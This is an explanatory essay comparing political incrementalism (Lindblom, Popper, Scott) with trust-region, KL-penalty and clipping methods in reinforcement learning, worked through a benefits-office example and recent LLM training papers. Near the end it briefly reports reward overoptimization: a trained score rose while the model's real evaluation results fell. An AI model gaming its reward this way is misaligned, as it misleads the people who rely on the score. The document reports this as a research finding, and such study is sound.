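# Trust regions and conservative policy updates compared with policy incrementalism

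## What incrementalists advise and what a bounded policy update does

Incrementalism is the view that governments should make small, revisable changes to existing policy. The American political economist Charles Lindblom gave its best-known statement in 1959. The philosopher Karl Popper had offered related advice in the 1940s, and the political scientist James Scott did so in 1998. All three start from the premise that nobody can model a society well enough to redesign it, and conclude that a government does better to change a little, watch what happens and correct.

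Some machine learning methods resemble this advice. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its way of acting by trial and error, and several common techniques limit how far a new version may depart from a current or trusted one. Here too, the reason is limited knowledge, since experience with one way of acting is a poor guide to a very different one.

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, while a public policy is a government measure such as a tax rate or an eligibility rule. The two can coincide, as in a thought experiment from *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024), where officials define a goal and some constraints, and a reinforcement-learning system then finds the tax rules that best reduce inequality. The thought experiment assumes that everyone already agrees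 on the goal, but much of the case for incrementalism rests on the observation that people seldom do.

### The advice

*The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (Lindblom, 1959) begins with an administrator who has to deal with inflation. He could list every relevant value in order of importance (full employment, reasonable profits, the protection of small savings, no stock market crash) and work out how much of one he would trade for another. He would then compare every possible measure, including abolishing prices and markets or abolishing all public controls, using economic theory as a guide to both. Lindblom called this the rational-comprehensive method, or the root method because it starts from fundamentals each time.

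In the method of successive limited comparisons, or the branch method, the administrator picks one main goal, such as level prices, and considers at most a few others. If asked, he would admit that he is ignoring the rest. He thinks of a few measures, most of them familiar from past controversies. No theory is precise enough to rank them, so he relies on the results of similar small steps in the past. One measure might offer steadier prices than another but a higher risk of unemployment, and by choosing between them he decides what he values and what to do at the same time. He expects to succeed only in part and to repeat the process.

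Lindblom thought the root method was impossible for complex problems and believed that officials already used the branch method, regardless of what textbooks taught. He quoted Charles Hitch, head of the RAND Corporation's economics division, who judged that a formal model could capture most of what matters for traffic on the George Washington Bridge but almost nothing of what matters in a major foreign-policy decision. According to the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a teaching summary of Lindblom's essay, the branch method neglects important outcomes, alternatives and values. Under this method, a good policy is one that analysts agree on, rather than one that suits a stated end.

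Popper's version puts more weight on learning. He contrasted "utopian" engineering, which remodels a whole society to a blueprint, with "piecemeal" engineering, which changes one institution at a time to relieve a specific problem such as unemployment or disease. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that reforming many institutions at once is useless as an experiment because nobody can tell which change produced which effect. His political objection was that remodelling a society takes great power, and people with great power tend to silence critics, so the planners lose the reports of harm they need to correct their mistakes.

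Popper supported a minimum income for all citizens, and in the 1940s he classed the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, though neither is small by most measures. By "piecemeal" he seems to mean something closer to "confined enough for an observer to trace the effects", which limits the size of a change only indirectly, by requiring that people can learn from it.

Policymakers often don't get quick, accurate feedback on small changes. Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* uses American health care as its example, drawing on a book by the economists Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav. Reformers patched one problem, the patch created another, and the accumulated patches became a system with serious flaws. A car maker who adjusts a model every year soon learns accurately what each change did, but a health reformer usually does not. This is a reason to be less confident in piecemeal reform, but not a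 reason to favor wholesale reform, which has to rely on the same poor feedback.

Scott came to the subject through disasters, among them Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian farmers into planned villages. The planners' first intervention was so large, he argued, that they could not put many of their missteps right. Scott (1998), in *Seeing Like a State*, offered four rules of thumb for making such schemes less dangerous:

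- Take small steps. Presume that nobody can know the consequences in advance, move a little, stand back, observe, and only then plan the next move.
- Favour reversibility. Prefer measures that people can easily undo if they turn out to be mistakes.
- Plan on surprises. Prepare farmland so that it could grow any of several crops, and design housing that families can rearrange.
- Plan on human inventiveness. Assume that the people who join a project later will have, or will develop, the insight to improve it.

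Only the rule about small steps concerns the size of a change, and size doesn't determine whether a change can be reversed. A small dam may permanently flood a valley, while a large temporary tax cut can expire on schedule. *Assessing incrementalism*, a later review of the theory, lists reversibility among its founding assumptions and notes that this assumption has been challenged by work on path dependence, the way early choices close off later ones. Scott saw benefits in some large steps, crediting the first land reforms in revolutionary Russia and China with enfranchising millions of people who had lived in virtual serfdom. He reserved his warning for the combination of sweeping theory and authoritarian power.

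### Three reasons for small steps

The most familiar reason for taking small steps is limited foresight. Scott granted that planners can guess the immediate consequences of a measure with some confidence, but argued that nobody can specify the second- and third-order consequences or how they interact. This supports small steps only if somebody observes the result of each step before taking the next, and if a single mistake is survivable.

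Incrementalists also favour small changes because values can be unsettled. A society may disagree about how much unemployment to accept for steadier prices, and an official may not know his own answer until he faces a definite choice. Lindblom concluded that the official "cannot first clarify his values and then choose among policies". Similar policies differ in only a few respects, so comparing them requires fewer value judgements.

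The remaining reason concerns existing knowledge that no central office holds. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the standard account in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which distinguished scientific knowledge from knowledge "of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle. Hayek argued that such facts cannot reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for the decision.

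Hayek's shipper could tell somebody what he knows, but the philosopher Michael Polanyi drew attention to tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully state. Most people can recognise a face without being able to list the features they use to do so, and Polanyi held that even scientific knowledge is partly tacit. Scott uses the Greek word metis for practical, local knowledge gained by experience. He repeats a story about a visiting doctor from India who walked through a Chicago hospital ward, sniffed the air and named the tropical disease that the hospital's tests had failed to identify. Scott avoided the phrase "folk wisdom" because it suggests that only traditional peoples have such knowledge, when factory workers and laboratory scientists depend on it too.

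Dispersed and tacit knowledge do not by themselves justify small steps by a central office. Hayek concluded that decisions should be decentralised to "the man on the spot", who can learn from prices what he needs to know about everyone else. A central office that changes its rules gradually is still making the decisions itself. An argument from Hayek or Scott for small central steps also needs the premise that existing practice already embodies much of what people on the spot know, so that a practice close to it will keep most of that knowledge. The formal methods depend on a similar premise whenever they treat current behaviour as the safe place to start.

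### A benefits office

Suppose an office handles claims for a benefit. It either approves payment for each claim based on the paperwork alone or sends someone to visit the claimant's home first. It now approves 20% of claims without a visit and is considering raising that to 30%.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gives the usual definition of reinforcement learning as the study of how an agent should act in an environment to maximise a cumulative reward. In such an office, the situation is whatever the office knows when it decides, such as the contents of the claim and the number of visits already waiting. The actions are to approve without a visit or to visit first. The reward is a number that scores what follows, perhaps one point for each correct payment made within a week, with points off for a wrong payment and for the cost of a visit. Actions also affect the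 next situation, since each visit ordered today lengthens tomorrow's queue. If the current situation contains everything relevant to predicting the next one, the problem is a Markov decision process.

Rewards arrive over time, and designers usually discount later ones. They pick a factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward that arrives t weeks from now by γ to the power t. With γ at 0.9, a point two weeks away counts as 0.81. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Someone has to choose the points and the discount factor before learning starts, and so settles the trade-offs that Lindblom's administrator could not settle in advance.

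The office also needs a measure of how different two policies are. A common choice is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler. For each action, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, weight that by the new probability, and add up the results. If the office treats all claims alike, its old policy is 20% and 80%, its new one is 30% and 70%, and the sum is:

KL(new, old) = 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8) ≈ 0.1216 − 0.0935 ≈ 0.028 nats

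A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. The order of comparison matters a little, because measuring the same change from new to old gives 0.026. Identical policies score zero, and a jump from 20% to 90% would score about 1.15. George Washington University's teaching page *How can we be sure each policy update makes things better* applies the same formula to a policy with two actions and accepts the update only if the result falls under a chosen bound. A bound of 0.01 nats would limit the benefits office to just under 26%.

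### Three ways to hold a policy back

Engineers use such measures, or substitutes for them, in three families of methods.

Some methods limit each update by keeping the new policy inside a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one that estimates made under the current one remain reliable. A program usually stores its policy as a long list of numerical parameters, and George Washington University's *Trust Regions* notes that a small change in the parameters can drastically change the probabilities of actions. Limiting the change in parameters would therefore give little protection, so engineers limit the change in behaviour instead. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* traces the idea back to the natural policy gradient of 2001, which scaled its steps by their effect on the policy's probabilities. Under suitable assumptions, such a limit guarantees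 that an update will not make performance worse. The method measures each change from the current policy, so the baseline moves with every update. An office that has gone from 20% to 30% measures its next step from 30%, and enough small steps could take it to 90%.

Other methods penalise distance from a fixed reference. The program maximises its reward minus some multiple of the KL divergence from that reference. With 20% as its permanent reference, the office could still go to 60% if the gain were large enough, but the penalty would reflect the full distance from 20%, however many steps the office took.

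The last family consists of pessimistic methods for offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns only from stored records, without trying new actions. Suppose the office has almost never approved a self-employed claimant without a visit. Its files then contain little about what would happen if it did, and an ordinary learning method might predict very good results from two lucky cases. A pessimistic method gives such poorly recorded actions a cautious, lower estimate of their value. The baseline is the policy that produced the records, and the method discourages departures from it only where there are few relevant records. Where the office has often tried both actions on similar claims, it can change its behaviour a great deal.

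### Earlier comparisons

Attouch and Soubeyran (2009), in *Worthwhile-to-move behaviors as temporary satisficing without too many sacrificing processes*, built a mathematical model that ranges from incrementalist muddling through to global optimisation, depending on friction, or how hard it is for an agent to change. An agent who faces friction tries at each step to do a little better than before, while an agent who faces none goes straight to the best option. The model leaves out agents who respond strategically to one another, which is a large omission for anyone who wants to apply it to government.

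The political scientist Jonathan Bendor found in *Incrementalism* (2015) that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive analysis had aged well, since the evidence on people's cognitive limits and conflicts of preference had grown stronger. Lindblom's positive recommendation had almost disappeared as a single coherent strategy, but its components were flourishing, especially in computer science and operations research. Bendor named local search, which looks for improvements near the present position; iterative adaptation, which adjusts and tries again; and the distributed intelligence of many minds. Computer scientists can use some of these without the others, and often combine them with optimisation, although Lindblom had presented them as an alternative to it. A single program that updates its policy under a bound searches locally and adapts repeatedly, but it works towards one score, and nobody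 inside the process disagrees about what that score should be.

The fullest comparison is in Cox (2019), *Muddling-Through and Deep Learning for Managing Large-Scale Uncertain Risks*, published in the *Journal of Benefit-Cost Analysis*. Cox expresses the comprehensive method as choosing an action a from a set A to maximise a reward R(a). In these terms, Lindblom's objections are that officials do not know R or do not agree on it, that A is too large to search, and that often no single authority has the power to choose.

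According to Cox, reinforcement learning removes much of the difficulty. The program starts with a guess about the value of each action and corrects it by a fraction, called the learning rate, of the difference between the actual and expected results. If the benefits office expects 5 points from an approval without a visit, gets 3, and uses a learning rate of 0.1, its new estimate is 4.8. The program needs no prior knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes, and for large classes of problems these small corrections lead to the policy that a full optimisation would have chosen. Cox therefore concludes that "muddling through and optimization are not opposed", since muddling through is one way to optimise.

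Cox states that the mathematics holds only if learning rates stay small enough and the environment contains no irreversible choices or fatal outcomes that would cut the learning short. Scott advised seeking reversible measures because so many are irreversible, whereas the theorem assumes a reversible world. Cox does point to methods for learning safely, and remarks that Lindblom had not dwelt on the possibility that a single misstep might lead to ruin.

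Cox also drew lessons for human organisations, one of which qualifies the preference for small steps. In some systems of several learning programs, each program does best to take small steps while its rewards exceed expectations and large ones when they fall short. Organisations, by contrast, often put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. Cox also advises separating the people who choose a measure from those who evaluate it. Programs that use the same data to pick an action and to score it overrate their choices, and he expects the same of agencies. He recommends studying what earlier decisions, such as air pollution rules, achieved.

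Cox is least convincing on disputed values. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued in 1973 that social problems are "wicked" because, among other things, a plural society has no undisputed public good to maximise. Cox answers that teams of robots and drones already cope with unclear roles, changing surroundings and scattered information, and that many of the remaining differences are in scale rather than kind. But the designers of a robot team give its members a common reward. Cox says his advice about learning from one another applies mainly to teams that share a goal, and such teams do not have the problem Rittel and Webber described.

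Cox's small step is also mostly a learning rate, which sets how much an estimate changes after a surprise. It does not by itself limit how much behaviour changes. If two actions have nearly equal estimates and the program always picks the higher one, a tiny correction can switch every decision from one action to the other. Trust regions, penalties and pessimism address behaviour more directly, so they are closer to what incrementalists recommend. They also require more from the designer, who must supply a baseline policy, a way to measure departures from it or to judge where the records are sparse, and grounds for believing that policies close to the baseline will have consequences close to those already seen. That belief is a claim about how the benefits office's claimants and staff will behave, so bounding the departure from current practice may assume a model of society rather than replace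 one.

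## Setting how far one step may go

For trust regions, a theorem gives a reason for that belief. It limits how wrong a prediction about a new policy can be, based on how far that policy is from the one that produced the data. In the benefits office, it can guarantee an improvement only for steps of about one percentage point. Engineers usually take much larger steps than the theorem supports, and Lindblom recommended small steps for conditions in which the theorem's assumptions fail.

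### Why predictions get worse with distance

The advantage of an action is the number of extra points the office can expect if it takes that action once and then returns to its current policy, including points from later effects such as a shorter queue for visits. In each situation, the advantages average to zero under the current policy, because they compare each action with the policy's own average.

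Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used an exact formula for the gain from a change of policy. For each situation, the formula multiplies the average advantage of the actions the new policy would choose by how often that policy would reach the situation, with later visits counting less. It then adds the results for all situations.

The office can't apply this formula directly, because its records show how often situations arise under the old policy, not the new one. It can use the old frequencies instead, which gives a surrogate estimate, but the result can be badly wrong. Imagine that the queue for visits is long in 90% of weeks. In those weeks, approving 30% of claims without a visit would gain 0.05 points a week, because claimants would wait less. In the other weeks it would lose 0.10 points, because visits happen quickly and catch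 mistakes. The surrogate estimate is:

0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.10 = a gain of 0.035 points a week

But fewer visits also mean shorter queues. If the queue is long in only half of all weeks under the new policy, the true result is:

0.5 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.10 = a loss of 0.025 points a week

The office correctly predicted what would happen in each kind of week but misjudged how often each kind would occur. According to the paper *Safe Policy Iteration*, values learned under one policy predict another policy's performance well when the two policies lead to similar situations. Keeping the policies themselves similar is one way to ensure this.

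*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) notes that the surrogate matches true performance in value and slope at the current policy. Any sufficiently small step that improves the surrogate therefore also improves true performance, but this match doesn't determine how small the step has to be.

### From mixing policies to limiting any change

Policy iteration, a standard method, estimates the value of each action in every situation and then switches to the action with the highest estimate. With exact values, this never makes performance worse. Most programs, however, have to approximate the values by generalising from the situations in their experience to others. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) describes how the resulting errors can make policies oscillate instead of improving.

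Kakade and Langford's remedy was to move only part of the way towards the new policy:

new policy = (1 − α) × old policy + α × candidate policy

The candidate is the policy with the best surrogate estimate. Suppose it approves every claim without a visit, and α is 0.125. The office then follows the candidate for one claim in eight and its old policy for the rest, so it approves 30% of claims without a visit.

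Kakade and Langford proved that performance after such an update is at least the surrogate estimate minus a penalty. In the simplified form that Schulman and colleagues give, the predicted gain is proportional to the step size α and the penalty to α², so halving the step halves the predicted gain but cuts the penalty to a quarter. If the surrogate predicts any gain from the candidate, a small enough step is guaranteed to improve performance.

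Mixtures are awkward in practice, partly because each update adds another policy to the mix. Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee to any pair of policies:

true performance of the new policy ≥ surrogate estimate − C × largest KL(old, new)

C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

Here "largest" means the largest divergence in any situation, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any situation. At the current policy the penalty is zero and the surrogate is exact, so a program that always picks the policy with the highest right-hand side will never make performance worse. If no policy scores higher than the current one, the program keeps the current one.

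One way to prove the result is to imagine two copies of the office, one following each policy. Here α is the largest difference between the two policies in any situation, such as 0.1 for a move from 20% to 30%. The copies can make the same choice at least 1 − α of the time, and while they do, they face the same situations. After ten decisions, the chance that their choices have differed at least once is at most about 10% if α is 0.01, but 65% if α is 0.1. Once their choices differ, the surrogate may be based on the wrong situations.

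The size of this error also depends on α. Where the policies agree, the new policy's average advantage is zero, and where they differ by α, its size is at most 2αε. The chance that the policies have chosen different actions before the t-th decision is at most αt. The error at that decision is therefore at most 4εα²t, which is the product of these two bounds, doubled because the average advantage can be positive in the states one policy reaches and negative in those the other reaches. Discounting these errors and summing them over all future decisions gives 4εγα²/(1 − γ)². The KL divergence is never smaller than α², so it can replace α² in the penalty.

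### What the theorem allows the benefits office

Suppose the office makes one decision a week and changes its policy the same way in every situation. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, C = 360. The surrogate predicts the largest gain when approving without a visit always has an advantage of 1, the most that ε allows. A visit must then have an advantage of −0.25, so that the average under the current policy is zero (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0). If the office goes from approving 20% without a visit to 21%, the average advantage becomes 0.21 × 1 − 0.79 × 0.25 = 0.0125 points a week. The discounted weeks add up to 10, so the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.125 points.

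| New share approved without a visit | Best possible surrogate gain | KL(old, new) | Penalty | Lowest possible change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5% | 0.063 | 0.00008 | 0.028 | +0.035 |
| 21% | 0.125 | 0.00030 | 0.110 | +0.015 |
| 22% | 0.250 | 0.00119 | 0.429 | −0.18 |
| 30% | 1.250 | 0.02573 | 9.264 | −8.0 |

The theorem can guarantee an improvement only for steps of up to about 1.1 points, and the guaranteed gain is greatest at about half that size. With steps of that half size, the office would need about 15 updates to reach 30%, provided conditions stayed equally favourable and it had fresh, exact estimates each time.

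The limit gets stricter as the future matters more. With γ at 0.99, C rises to 39,600 and the largest guaranteed step falls to about 0.1 points. Treating each claim as a separate decision has a similar effect. An office that handles 100 claims a week and discounts by 0.9 a week has a discount factor of about 0.999 per claim, so its largest guaranteed step is about 0.01 points, or one more claim in every 10,000.

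A step without a guarantee may still do no harm. In this favourable case, approving without a visit is equally good in every situation, so it doesn't matter which situations come up more often, and going to 30% would deliver the full gain of 1.25 points. The penalty is so large because it covers the worst environment compatible with the chosen values of ε and γ, and the office may not know that its own environment is better.

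The limit is also severe partly because of how it is derived. In the same example, the simplified bound for mixtures would guarantee steps of up to 4.4 points. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) derived a tighter bound for general policies, which uses the average change across situations and the new policy's own average advantage. This bound would allow steps of up to 5.6 points. At γ = 0.99, the two limits fall to about 0.4 and 0.5 points. Achiam and colleagues still judged that fully guaranteed steps would be too small to be practical.

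### What practical methods give up

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence. The program makes a batch of decisions under its current policy and estimates the advantages from the results. It then finds the direction of change that raises the surrogate most for a given change in behaviour, and takes the largest step that seems to fit within the limit. After the step, it checks that the surrogate has improved and the divergence is within the limit (Wu, 2022, *Advanced policy space methods*, MIT lecture slides). If either check fails, it tries a smaller step.

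TRPO departs from the theorem in several ways. An engineer chooses the limit, usually by trial and error. The program limits the average divergence across situations because a separate limit for each would be impractical, but the average can stay low even when the policy changes a lot in a few situations. The program also estimates the advantages from a limited number of decisions. Schulman and colleagues nevertheless found that TRPO tended to improve with each update when it controlled simulated swimming, hopping and walking robots and when it played Atari games. Limiting the average divergence worked about as well as limiting the maximum.

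Achiam and colleagues worked out how much of the guarantee remains. If the true advantages are known, a step within a limit of δ nats can reduce performance by at most √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the size of the new policy's largest average advantage in any situation. With γ at 0.9, the benefits office could lose up to about 0.93 points by going to the edge of its 0.01-nat limit, at just under 26%, while the surrogate could predict a gain of at most 0.73. With γ at 0.99, the formula rules out almost nothing, because the possible loss is about 102 points, more than the office could earn in total at a point a week.

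Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, appeared in 2017 as an alternative that needs less computation. For each action the program took, PPO divides the action's new probability by its old one. If the action turned out better than average, PPO stops encouraging it once this ratio passes an upper limit, typically 1.2. If the action turned out worse, PPO stops discouraging it once the ratio falls below about 0.8. This rule, called clipping, removes the incentive to go further, but the ratio can still move past the limits because learning from one situation can also change behaviour in others.

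PPO became the standard method for training language models by reinforcement learning, but its success is only modest evidence that clipping itself helps. Wu asks what makes PPO work and points to studies of implementation details, such as how engineers scale rewards and set up the network before training.

### Rare and common actions

Clipping limits proportional change, so how far the benefits office can shift toward approving without a visit depends on which action prompted the shift. If the office learns from a successful approval without a visit, clipping lets the rate of such approvals rise only 4 points, from 20% to 24% (20% × 1.2). If it learns from an unsuccessful visit, clipping lets visits fall from 80% to 64% (80% × 0.8), so approvals without a visit can rise 16 points, to 36%.

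The problem is worse in language models, where an action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word) and a model may have about 100,000 to choose from. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a rise from 0.00001 to 0.001 in a token's probability multiplies it by 100, so clipping blocks it, although the model's behaviour barely changes. At 20% per update, that rise would take 26 updates. Clipping does allow a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81, although the model then chooses a different token 20% of the time instead of 1%.

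A government would get the same result by capping the annual change in every budget line at 20%. A pilot scheme costing 1 million could grow by only 200,000 in one year, however well it worked, while a service costing 10 billion could lose 2 billion.

Qi and colleagues replaced the ratio with an estimate of how much the probabilities had moved. The simplest version measures the absolute change in the chosen token's probability and, once that change exceeds about 0.15 or 0.2, blocks updates that would increase it. They tested this on 1,460 maths problems that a small model could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should eventually reach 100%, and theirs came close. Methods with no limit on the change in behaviour eventually collapsed, even with very low learning rates, so the low learning rate that Cox mostly relied on to keep the step small was not enough in this experiment.

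The collapse came from updates that lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 after a poor result. These made up at most 0.5% of updates, and blocking them alone kept training stable. This supports limiting drastic changes more than it supports making every change small.

AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a model's answers beat a reference model's. Before training, the model won 59.4% of comparisons, adjusted for answer length. Training raised this to 77.1% with GRPO, a common variant of PPO, and to 80.9% with the replacement method.

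*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the ratio but gave each action its own limits. Under ordinary clipping, an action with a probability of 8% can rise by only 1.6 percentage points. BandPO sets the upper limit at the highest probability the action could reach if all the others shrank in proportion and the KL divergence stayed within a bound such as 0.05 nats. With that bound, the same action can rise by about 11 points. For an action that already has a probability of 80%, BandPO is stricter than ordinary clipping and stops it at about 90% instead of 96%.

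Li and colleagues trained four models and measured their average accuracy on competition maths problems, with 32 attempts at each:

| Model | Ordinary clipping | Higher upper limit for all actions | BandPO | BandPO with looser limits for common actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 39.5% | 40.4% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6% | 20.5% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0% | 48.4% | 51.4% | 50.6% |
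| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.4% | 47.2% |

Giving rare actions more freedom to change helped, but doing the same for common actions hurt slightly. A limit of 0.05 nats did better than 0.03 or 0.10 on the two models for which the researchers varied it. They had to find this value by experiment because the theorem does not give one in this range.

A trust region can also push back gradually instead of setting a sharp cut-off. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the effect of each update that moves away from the old policy by 1 − D/δ, where D is the absolute change in the token's probability. The multiplier shrinks as D approaches δ and becomes negative beyond it, which reverses the update. Across six training set-ups, this method matched or beat the best alternative. Training without a trust region lost accuracy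 in three of the six, once falling from 25% to 17%, but did well in some of the others. A badly designed limit made results worse.

It is less clear why the method works. Yao and colleagues report setting δ to 12.5, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the formula as printed would weaken an update by at most 8% and never reverse it. Either the software scales δ differently or very mild restraint was enough.

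Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, varied the limit according to how much there was to learn. Their program tries each problem eight times. A successful attempt gets the highest upper limit if it is the only success, and a lower one as successes become more common. Compared with fixed clipping, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school maths competition, rose from 16.2% to 17.9% for one model and from 41.3% to 44.0% for another. On easier AMC problems, the first model's accuracy fell from 55.3% to 53.4%, and its average over six maths tests barely changed, from 37.7% to 37.9%. Most of the comparisons use single training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

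All these methods use the theorem's idea of a trust region, but none takes steps small enough for its guarantee to apply. Qi and colleagues derived a version of the bound for language models, in which the penalty grows roughly with the square of an answer's length. For answers of 1,000 tokens with scores between 0 and 1, if the probabilities for every token shift by a tenth of a percentage point, the penalty is about 2, which is more than any policy could gain. The threshold Qi and colleagues use in practice is at least 150 times larger than that shift. The case for such thresholds is that they work in experiments, and engineers can run many and discard the failures.

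### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem assumes that the office's environment is fixed, so an action in a given situation always has the same chances of each result, even if claimants learn that visits have become rarer. It also assumes that the reward scores every outcome correctly and that the office knows the exact advantage of every action under its current policy.

Even software does not fully meet the requirement for data from the current policy. Developers often use one program to generate a language model's answers and another to train it, and Qi and colleagues show that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. A real benefits office falls much further short. A program can choose at random between actions for similar claims and compare the results, but staff probably skip visits when a claim looks safe, so good results from those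 claims are weak evidence of what would happen with the next 10%.

Lindblom advised small steps because officials lack this kind of knowledge and have no agreed reward to begin with. A limit on each step does not make up for a wrong reward. When Qi and colleagues kept training the model they had tested on AlpacaEval, the score it was trained to maximise rose from 51 to 70, but its AlpacaEval results got worse.

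Officials also draw on evidence from earlier policies, whereas TRPO uses only data from its current one. Travelwest's *No. 94 Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, a briefing for transport planners, stresses that officials know in detail the steps that led to the present policy, while outsiders do not. An official who remembers several past changes may know how people reacted to them, but a theorem about a fixed environment does not account for such reactions.

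The theorem does support Scott's warning about second- and third-order consequences, because it calls for caution only on account of a change's later effects. If γ is 0, only the immediate result counts, C is also 0, and any change that improves the surrogate is safe, however large.

A small step offers weaker protection to an office without exact advantages or a correct reward. The theorem works because smaller steps reduce the error from changed situations faster than they reduce the gain, but this isn't true of errors in the advantages themselves. Suppose the office believes that approving without a visit has an advantage of 1, when the true figure is −0.2. Moving from 20% to 21% would lose 0.025 points, and moving to 20.1% would lose 0.0025. The loss shrinks in proportion to the step, but no step is small enough to turn it into a gain. In the conditions Lindblom had in mind, a small step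 limits the damage and gives the office a chance to correct its mistake, provided the effect is large enough for somebody to notice, but it can't guarantee an improvement.

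## Choosing which policy to stay close to

Even if each step is limited, a series of steps can lead far from the starting policy, depending on which baseline policy the steps must stay close to. The baseline could be the latest policy, a fixed reference, or a model that imitates people the designer trusts. A program can stay close to any one of these while moving far from the others.

### How small steps add up

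Trust-region methods measure each change from the latest policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes a variant of PPO that does the same. It doubles its penalty on KL divergence after a step whose divergence is well above a target, and halves the penalty after a step whose divergence is well below it. Measuring from the latest policy keeps predictions usable, but it does not keep the program close to where it started.

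Suppose the benefits office raises the share of claims it approves without a visit by one percentage point, and does this twenty times. Each step measures about 0.0003 nats or less, and all twenty add up to about 0.005. But the distance from the first policy to the last is much larger:

KL(40%, 20%) = 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) ≈ 0.2773 − 0.1726 ≈ 0.105 nats

The gap arises because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. Halving a step quarters its divergence, so splitting a move into n equal steps divides the summed divergence by roughly n. If the office moved a tenth of a percentage point at a time, its 200 steps would add up to 0.0005 nats, and it would still end at 40%. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this quadratic growth to set a budget for total departure from a fixed model.

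Yearly budgets work similarly when officials start from last year's figure and argue only about the increase. A programme that grows by 2% a year is 49% larger after twenty years, although perhaps nobody voted for a rise that large. In Lindblom's branch method, the administrator also compares each measure with what the government does now.

Such drift is not always a fault. If the office checked the results of every step and liked them, 40% may be the right share. But nobody will compare 40% with 20% unless someone has kept the old figure, and staff who joined when the share was 35% may think of that as normal. A limit on each step slows the drift but does not cap the total. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that PPO's built-in restraint made the distance from the initial policy grow much more slowly.

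### What a fixed reference allows

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the fixed reference is usually the same model as it stood beforehand, after it had learned from example answers. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), that earlier model supplies fluency, the habit of following instructions and a sense of which responses are reasonable. Developers want to keep these qualities while raising the reward, so they have the program maximise:

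expected reward − β × KL(new, reference)

The number β sets the price of departure, in points of reward per nat. For a single decision, the best policy has an exact formula, which Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives with a little calculus. Write π(a) for the new probability of an action, ref(a) for its reference probability and r(a) for its reward. A small increase in π(a) changes the objective at this rate:

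r(a) − β × ln(π(a)/ref(a)) − β

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. At the best policy no such trade brings a gain, so the rate must be the same for every action. Calling that common rate λ and solving for π(a) gives:

π(a) = ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β) × exp(−1 − λ/β)

The last factor is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the new policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(reward/β). This policy is the only maximum because the objective curves downwards in every direction.

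If the reference takes an action with probability 0.001, and that action scores one point more than any alternative, the formula multiplies the action's odds by exp(1/β). When β is 0.1, that factor is about 22,000 and the probability rises to about 96%, compared with a factor of 2.7 and a probability of about 0.27% when β is 1. The 96% policy lies 6.4 nats from the reference, but at a β of 0.1 the penalty for that distance is only 0.64 points, against a gain of nearly 0.96.

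Depending on β, a program that "stays close to the reference" may do almost the opposite of what the reference does. But *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) points out two limits that hold at the optimum when rewards are between 0 and 1. No outcome becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it is under the reference, and an outcome that the reference never produces still has probability zero.

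A fixed reference policy resembles a constitution because every later update is compared with the same original, as every new law is compared with the same text. Both can also preserve the mistakes they started with. But a constitution usually forbids some measures however popular they are, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a KL penalty. A closer parallel would be a rule that required a bigger majority the further a law departed from the constitution.

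Some evidence suggests that distance from the starting point matters in itself. In *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on training language models, Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal on how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. The KL divergence between the initial and final models, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much earlier skill the models lost. Reinforcement learning also tended to find solutions near the initial model, even without a penalty for moving away from it, because it learns from answers the model already gives.

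### Resetting the reference

A fixed reference limits improvement if the best policy is far from it. Suppose approving without a visit is worth 0.1 points more per claim than visiting, and β is also 0.1. If the reference approves 20% of claims without a visit, the formula raises that share to 40%. Repeating the calculation every year with the same reference gives 40% each time. If the office instead uses each year's result as the next year's reference, the share rises to 65% and then 83%.

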